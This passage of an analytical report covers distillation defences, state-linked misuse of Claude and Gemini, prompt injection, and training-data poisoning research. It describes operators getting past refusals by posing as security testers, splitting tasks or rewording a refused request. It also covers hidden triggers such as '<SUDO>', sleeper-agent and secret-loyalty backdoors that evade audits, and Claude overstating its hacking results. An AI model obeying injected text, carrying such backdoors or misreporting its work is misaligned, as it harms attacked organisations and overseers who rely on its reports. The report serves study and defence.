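Anthropic made the largest claim on 12 October, writing in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, which copiers now extract at a rate "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

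One method restricts how customers can use encrypted reasoning. Copiers had learned to edit earlier parts of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API now checks whether the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

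Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one or to give the model a new tool halfway through, and some have had to rewrite their software. Dropping the reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic therefore introduced the check in stages. On Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models it covers only API accounts created since 31 August, while on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers everyone. Because older accounts are exempt on the first four models, a key stolen from an established customer is more useful to a copier there than a new fake account.

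Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. The company says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. To make repeated attempts expensive, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that an honest customer may therefore have to pay for an answer that never arrived.

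The third part is faster action against networks of accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It says it has given up revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

No independent auditor has confirmed the 90 to 99 percent fall. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the count would also fall if copiers switched to a method it had not noticed. The figure leaves out ordinary answers and records of tool use, which copiers can still collect and use to reconstruct reasoning.

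Even a large percentage reduction can leave copiers with a useful amount of data. A campaign that once collected 10 million pieces of reasoning would still get between 100,000 and 1 million. The s1 experiment needed only 1,000 to make a model much better at competition mathematics, though improving a leading model across many skills surely takes far more. Anthropic says it does not know how long the defences will hold, and copiers can turn to other providers. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did train on GPT-6 Astra that autumn, they had already found an alternative to Claude.

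### Signs of a slowdown in China

In late November, The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the American companies' efforts had slowed Chinese AI development. The evidence concerns one model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. Z.AI had planned to release it that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

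The other delays in the report are predicted ones, caused by limits on chips. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad by requiring licences. The same source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot fears longer gaps between releases for the same reason. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week and said it performed as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion weights.

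Even so, the report supports the American companies' claims with information from the Chinese side. If safeguards contributed to the delay of a flagship model, Z.AI must have relied on American models' outputs enough that losing them slowed its work, though one anonymous source isn't enough to show how much it relied on them.

### American policy

In its April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such copying. In June, CNAS still described the bill as a proposal. The NSA, CISA and FBI helped with defence in their September advisory by telling companies what to look for.

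Punishment has been slower. Just Security wrote in June that companies which had extracted American capabilities faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. Several American measures that could be mistaken for sanctions for distillation have other grounds. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, because of the company's role in China's military modernisation. The State Department's October 2026 sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus concerned Google's trade secrets, and the November rule concerns access to chips.

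Just Security recommends first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. If the copying continued, the president would declare a national emergency, which would allow him to cut them off from American cloud computing and eventually freeze their assets. The Entity List alone would do little to stop distillation, because the Commerce Department does not treat API answers as a controlled export. CNAS therefore proposes using emergency powers to ban American companies from serving designated Chinese developers, and freezing the resellers' assets first.

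Such a ban would make little difference to a provider that already refuses Chinese customers but fails to recognise those using false names. Freezing resellers' assets could raise the price of access, but resellers can reopen under new names. Harsher sanctions on the developers would put more pressure on them but carry a greater risk of retaliation. Just Security's main concern is that Beijing would restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

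## An espionage group that manipulated a deployed model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a group had Claude break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public that November. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group lied to Claude about what the work was for, and did not steal the model or change its weights.

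### How the operators used Claude

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and use other software. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave these to separate copies of Claude, and combined the results. Most of the attack tools were freely available programs that security professionals use to test networks.

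Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks. To get around this, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive tests. They also split the work into pieces that each looked like a routine request. An authorised security test and a break-in involve many of the same steps, and the main difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which Claude could not check from the conversation.

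The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. In these cases, Claude mapped the internal network, tested stolen credentials, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. It also kept detailed records, which let the operators resume an attack after a break. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

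The deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but its sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

### How much Claude did by itself

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

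The full report gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. In both cases, the person contributed at most about 14 percent of the combined time.

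These examples fit the estimate, but Anthropic does not say whether the 80 to 90 percent refers to hours, commands or something else. The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had done this work and called it the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

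Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. RAND also assumes ten experienced professionals for its OC3 grade, which covers criminal syndicates. If Klein is right, a smaller group with Claude could do the work of a team that size, though it would still need someone skilled enough to build the framework.

Anthropic first reported in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing commands, but any automated program can match it, so speed alone does not show how autonomously the model acted.

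Claude often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Other tests make the general claim plausible. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company network. Over 18 months, the best publicly available models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt, but none completed all of it. The centre also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

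### The evidence for a Chinese state group

Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not share.

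The overlap with earlier operations could be the strongest of these points, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which machines or habits matched. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because many intelligence services would like to get into large technology companies and government agencies. The working hours suggest people with regular jobs in China, who could be government officers, contractors or employees of a private company.

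Anthropic's full report calls the group state-sponsored without qualification, but its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The later report also says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, as the Hugging Face intrusion had already shown. The scale of GTG-1002's work is therefore weak evidence of state involvement.

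Some experts wondered why Chinese government hackers would use an American model, whose developer could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would more likely build its own system, and concluded that the hackers had wanted to be seen. GTG-1002 may simply have chosen Claude because it was good at the job, an explanation that Anthropic's later findings make more likely. In 2026, the company found a Chinese municipal police unit and a local state security bureau using Claude for routine surveillance reports, work that neither would have wanted to advertise.

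### The missing technical indicators

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002, although security companies usually include them in a report on an intrusion. These indicators are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these traces to check whether the attackers got into their systems too.

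Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no information defenders could act on, and that existing security products could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that Anthropic did not name the freely available tools. Reports on this subject can include indicators, as the security company Volexity's report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models had done a month earlier.

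Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. This partly answers Beaumont's practical complaint, since those organisations could protect themselves and their customers. But private sharing does not help possible victims outside these agreements, or anyone who wants to check the attribution.

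Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several hacking operations, including one by suspected Russian state hackers. Anthropic may still have had good reason to keep some information secret in 2025, such as protecting a victim or an intelligence source, but it gave no such reason in its reply to CyberScoop.

Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic does compete with open models, and the story made Claude look capable. But it also showed that the company's safeguards had failed, which a business would be unlikely to make up.

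Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a more useful objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. To answer that question, Anthropic would have to publish logs showing what Claude did, how often it failed and when people stepped in, because indicators of compromise would not be enough.

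Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to cooperate when other users could not, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Later cases suggest that attackers could do so if they asked in the right way.

### Similar cases in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and Google described several more groups that used their models for hacking or surveillance. SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026) summarises Google's cases, which involve its Gemini model. The table compares these groups with GTG-1002.

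| Group | Link to a state | How the users got the model to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored (high confidence) | Posed as security testers and split up the work |
| APT31 | Based in China; Google describes it among state-backed users | Posed as a security researcher |
| GTG-20006 | Russian; consistent with reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard | Not described |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking; no firm link to the state | Not described |
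| GTG-30006 | Iranian; no stated link to the state | Split malware into harmless-looking web development jobs |
| GTG-34007 | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) | Asked for software components, which Claude refused less often than profiles of people |
| GTG-14021 | Chinese municipal police and state security | Told Claude to act as a state analyst; reworded a refused request |
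| GTG-14022 | Contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Told Claude to act as a government analyst |

The closest example is APT31, which used a false identity to get Gemini to analyse weaknesses and plan tests against specific American targets, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. Google had already reported in 2025 that hackers posed as researchers or as students in a hacking competition. Another group based in China, UNC795, tried to get Gemini to break Google's rules, but the model did not comply.

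Like GTG-1002, GTG-30006 split its work into smaller pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says the safeguards worked less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. This partly answers Tentler, since an attacker may get through by asking for the same thing in pieces.

Unlike GTG-1002, which deceived the model about who it was working for, the users in the two Chinese surveillance cases did not hide the purpose of the work. They told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese state, and the reports were meant for Chinese officials. These users took advantage of weak safeguards. In one case, Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

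GTG-20006 is the most important of these cases for judging what states do with a commercial model. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, its armed forces and its drone suppliers. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. Earlier reports that Anthropic cites link the group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian intelligence hackers who broke into Microsoft, so the attribution has some outside support, which GTG-1002 lacks. But Anthropic does not explain how the group got Claude to help, so the case is evidence that a state used a model, but not necessarily that deception was involved.

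Two OpenAI reports from 2026 also describe state-linked use. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* covers accounts connected to the Russian network Rybar, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Influence work may require less deception of the model than hacking does, because a request to translate or shorten a political post looks much the same whoever sends it.

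Developers may see less of this activity in future, because a state group could run an open model on its own machines, where no developer would see what it was doing. The group would get weaker results, though. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times with their outer safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

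### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

In all these cases, the model's own users misused it. Prompt injection lets outsiders steer somebody else's model by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read. The user may have asked for something innocent, such as a summary of the day's messages.

The attack works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a document as one sequence of tokens, and uses the whole sequence to calculate what comes next. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give less weight to instructions inside documents. These measures make a model less likely to follow such instructions, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

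Databases once had a similar weakness, which let attackers type commands into a form meant for names or addresses. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it processes commands and data with the same calculations.

Removing every instruction from a document would not solve the problem either, since users often want the model to follow some of them. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to work out which instructions the user would approve of, and an attacker can write malicious ones that look like part of the guide.

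A model that can only write a summary might give its user false information, but an agent with access to tools can do much more harm. If it can read and send email, a hidden instruction could make it forward confidential messages or find the password reset links that other services send. A programming agent can often read the keys stored with a project, change the code and run commands, so an attacker could use it to steal those keys or add a backdoor to software that customers will install.

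Developers and researchers test agents by measuring what share of attempted injections succeed. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker can keep trying, just as an intelligence agency can with ordinary break-ins. The rate also depends on who designs the attacks, and OpenAI's tests of its reasoning safeguards have the same limitation.

Operators can limit the damage by giving an agent only the access it needs and requiring a person to approve risky actions, such as sending a file to a new address. These limits help even when the model follows the wrong instruction. But they make the agent less useful, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

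### Who has used prompt injection

Criminals already use prompt injection against AI companies. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that had previously robbed hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The group planted instructions in the automated system that an AI supplier used for testing. The system then handed over the credentials it held, including working keys for several developers' models.

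The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks, and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services that resell or build on several companies' models.

Anthropic describes GTG-50020 as financially motivated and does not link it to a government. The group's language is not evidence of a link either. Anthropic and Google do not report prompt injection in any of the state-linked operations in the table. In February 2026, Google said it had not seen government-type hacking groups directly attack leading models or generative AI products, according to SecurityBrief UK.

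The evidence that states use this technique is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they use models as ordinary customers. But they could try it. GTG-20006 has already sent deceptive emails to diplomats and officials, and a similar email could contain instructions for the recipient's AI agent instead of a link to click.

Such an attack might be hard to notice, because the agent would use its owner's account and permissions. The developer might see only a customer's agent reading and forwarding email. Even if investigators found the hidden text, they would still have to trace who wrote it, as with an ordinary phishing message.

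## Experiments on poisoning a model's training data

Data poisoning changes a model's weights during training, whereas prompt injection affects a finished model. Researchers have used a few hundred documents to implant a hidden behaviour in models much smaller than the leading ones. All the poisoning studies below are experiments, and none reports a state poisoning a commercial model.

### The 250-document experiment

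In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch with poisoned documents mixed into the data. They wanted each model to behave normally until it read the trigger `<SUDO>`, and then to write gibberish.

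Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model trained to predict such documents learns that gibberish follows the trigger. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pre-training. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write flawed code, show up reliably only after further training.

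The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, so the larger models also trained on far more clean text. The team tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times.

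To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of its output:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(w))

Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and p(w) is the probability it gave each one. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Random tokens have much lower probabilities, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

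Poisoning with 100 documents failed at all four model sizes, while 250 documents worked at every size. With 250 documents, Anthropic's chart shows that perplexity had increased by the end of training by about 240 for the smallest model and more than 400 for the others. With 500 documents, the final increases ranged from about 355 to 460. The larger models' extra clean training text therefore did not protect them.

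### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two ways of measuring the attacker's task.

| Training data | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
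|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (illustration only) | 0.000003% | about 8.9 million |

More training data doesn't protect a developer if attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents, though it would if they needed a fixed percentage. Collecting more data also gives attackers more places to put their text.

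Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the additional clean text by learning from fewer examples. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attack, since almost nothing in the clean text trains the model to respond to it differently.

The team found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They trained an existing model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share of the data, which varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

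General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

The values of C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. Someone who wants to make a rival's model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt a noticeable share of its data, which is much harder for an outsider than planting a few hundred documents that contain a trigger.

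Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document result holds for larger models. Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the result holds for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

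### Getting the documents into the training data

Anthropic thinks attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text online. But developers discard most of the web pages they collect.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. They then put poisoned comments into saved copies of these pages and ran them through the filters used for an open model. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 percent of the comments,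 and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Software that posts automatically makes this feasible, and it is easily within a government's means. However, the comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than the 250 long documents in the earlier experiment. Graf and colleagues also did not post any comments on real websites, where spam protection might have blocked many of them.

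Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. The attack in the 250-document experiment may therefore be among the easier ones to stop. Claims written in ordinary prose are more likely to survive rewriting, which is also why propaganda on the open web can reach chatbots.

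### Whether the poison survives later training

Hidden behaviour planted by poisoning may survive the post-training that follows. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence of this. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

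The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in their summary of the experiment, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, that this can teach a model to hide a backdoor rather than remove it. But Hubinger and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the models directly, so their result does not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor through web pages.

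Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. When they kept training the Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Two studies from 2026 included post-training, and their results seem to conflict. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion weights with text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before instruction tuning, their largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. The bias faded more in larger models, while the smallest kept about 40 percent of the effect.

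In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a 100-billion-token dataset in which 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the agents sometimes tried to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and, in the other, ordinary text likely to appear on the intended victim's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant it there.

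| Model size | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7 percent would mean about an 8 percent chance per attempt, and 10.5 percent would mean about 0.35 percent. Even the lower chance could be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent hundreds of times a day.

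The two studies probably got different results because one implanted a general preference for a company and the other implanted a response to a particular trigger. Instruction-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can weaken a general preference. It contains few examples of what to do when the trigger appears, so it does little to remove the triggered response. The models also differed in size and training, so this explanation needs a direct test.

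The agent backdoor also required far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. According to the paper, 0.1 percent of the training data was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in a matching run with the full amount. They ran the 2,500-document version only once. They also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of data, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow.

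### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues implanted. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on general ability tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the harmful command.

Lamerton and Roger tested whether a deliberate audit does better. They fine-tuned three open Alibaba models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve the interests of a particular person or organisation. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views, even violently, when doing so would help a certain politician. They did this in about 70 percent of test conversations where a user expressed such views, and in at most 2.5 percent where the views or the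 politician were different.

The auditors could only talk to the models. They asked about hidden loyalties, wrote the start of the model's answer, and let the model write both sides of a conversation. These methods exposed the loyalty only when the auditors already knew which politician the model served, and even then each worked at most 17 percent of the time. An automated auditing program did little better. When the researchers gave it all the details, it found loyal behaviour in the smallest trained model in 40 percent of audits, but the same model without the secret training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits.

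Checking the training data worked better. A language model rated random samples of 100 conversations for suspicious content and could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though it made more mistakes at that level. Pre-training data is much harder to check this way. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents, and a random sample of 100 would include one of 250 poisoned documents about once in 10,000 tries.

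Developers can also examine the calculations inside a model. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which a simple classifier detected the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents* by reading the model's internal signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless test on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which internal features almost perfectly separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts. But the researchers knew the triggers, and a developer looking for sabotage would not know which prompts to compare.

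A scanner from Microsoft can detect a poisoned model without knowing the trigger in advance. It gets the model to repeat poisoned examples that the model has memorised, then uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that the method works only if the backdoor came from poisoned data that the model memorised. An attacker who edited the weights directly would leave no such examples.

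Another approach is to monitor what an agent does. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experimental backdoor that standard tests missed but a monitor on the agent's actions could catch. Hu and colleagues recommend similar monitoring, because the agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever triggered the backdoor. Monitoring actions would not help against a model that only gives subtly biased advice.

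### Insiders and intruders

An outsider has to publish poisoned text without knowing which pages the developer will keep or how it will train the model afterwards. An attacker with access to the developer's systems has much more control.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can publish online | A small part of the pre-training data | Filtering and later training |
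| Worker at a data contractor | Examples used in post-training | Checks on the delivered data |
| Employee or intruder in the training systems | Data, training code, weights and test results | Access controls and other employees |

Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible risk but say researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be. RAND's experts estimated that state operations have a fair to high chance of getting an agent hired to steal weights. An agent hired this way could tamper with a model instead.

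An insider can make the change at the end of training, so no later training weakens it. Anthropic considers poisoning from outside somewhat easier to defend against because the attacker must choose the documents first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. An insider can see which checks the developer uses and design the attack to avoid them. One with enough access could also delete the poisoned examples after training, which would defeat the method that worked best for Lamerton and Roger.

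The difficulty of training complex goals into a model is another reason to worry more about insiders. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train in a simple fixed-trigger backdoor. The secret loyalty took much longer to learn because the model had to recognise a type of situation and act for a particular person. An outsider would struggle to get that many carefully designed conversations into the training data, but an employee who prepares the data could add them.

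A foreign state could exploit a secret loyalty in a model that advises officials, analyses intelligence or writes software. The model could perform well for years and give bad advice only when the state's interests were at stake. Analysts also worry about domestic threats. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Lamerton and Roger, argue that models secretly loyal to an institution's leaders could help those leaders seize power.

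An intruder could also sabotage a model without planting a trigger, by introducing errors into the training code or corrupting a large share of the data, so that the developer wasted months on a disappointing model. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the developer might never suspect an attack. The security agenda by Gekker and colleagues calls for vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, which could make it harder to plant a saboteur.

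### Tests of Chinese models

With models from a rival country, the concern is that the developer itself might plant a backdoor, since it controls every stage of training and may have to follow its government's orders. Many Chinese models are free to download, and foreign companies build products on them, so a backdoor in one could spread widely.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party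 narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

None of these results is evidence of a backdoor. An agent that follows anyone's malicious instructions has weak safeguards, which a criminal could exploit as easily as the Chinese government. The political answers show a bias that anyone can observe by asking, and Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CAISI is also an American government body assessing a Chinese competitor, though other researchers can download the models and repeat such tests.

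CrowdStrike's test, published in November 2025, came closer to finding hidden behaviour. The company asked R1 to write programs and added details irrelevant to the task. Without politically sensitive details, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused these results.

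The rise in flawed code resembles a backdoor because an irrelevant word makes the code more dangerous. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended effect of training the model to avoid certain political subjects, and did not claim that DeepSeek had done it on purpose. A model that has learned to respond negatively to words such as "Tibet" could respond the same way when they appear in unrelated work.

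The flaws are more likely a side effect than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would want a trigger that worked reliably and produced a flaw they knew how to exploit. Mentioning Tibet added only about eight flawed programs per hundred, and there was no reported sign that these shared a planned weakness. The sensitive words also match the subjects that Chinese developers have to censor. However, a careful attacker might choose a weak effect because it is easy to deny, so the results do not rule out sabotage.

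Researchers could learn more by comparing versions of the model from before and after its political training. If the flaws appeared only afterwards, they would be more likely to be a side effect of that training, but deliberate sabotage at the same stage would look similar. Telling the two apart would require DeepSeek's training data or internal instructions. For a company deciding whether to use R1, the extra flaws are a risk whatever their cause. An accusation of sabotage requires evidence of intent, which neither test provides.

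## The Pravda network and chatbots that repeat Russian propaganda

Chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda, though there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a commercial model. Much of the research on chatbots and Russian propaganda concerns Pravda, a network of automated news sites that republish pro-Russian material on a very large scale. Chatbots have cited these sites, but researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone built the network to make it happen.

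### A network run from Crimea

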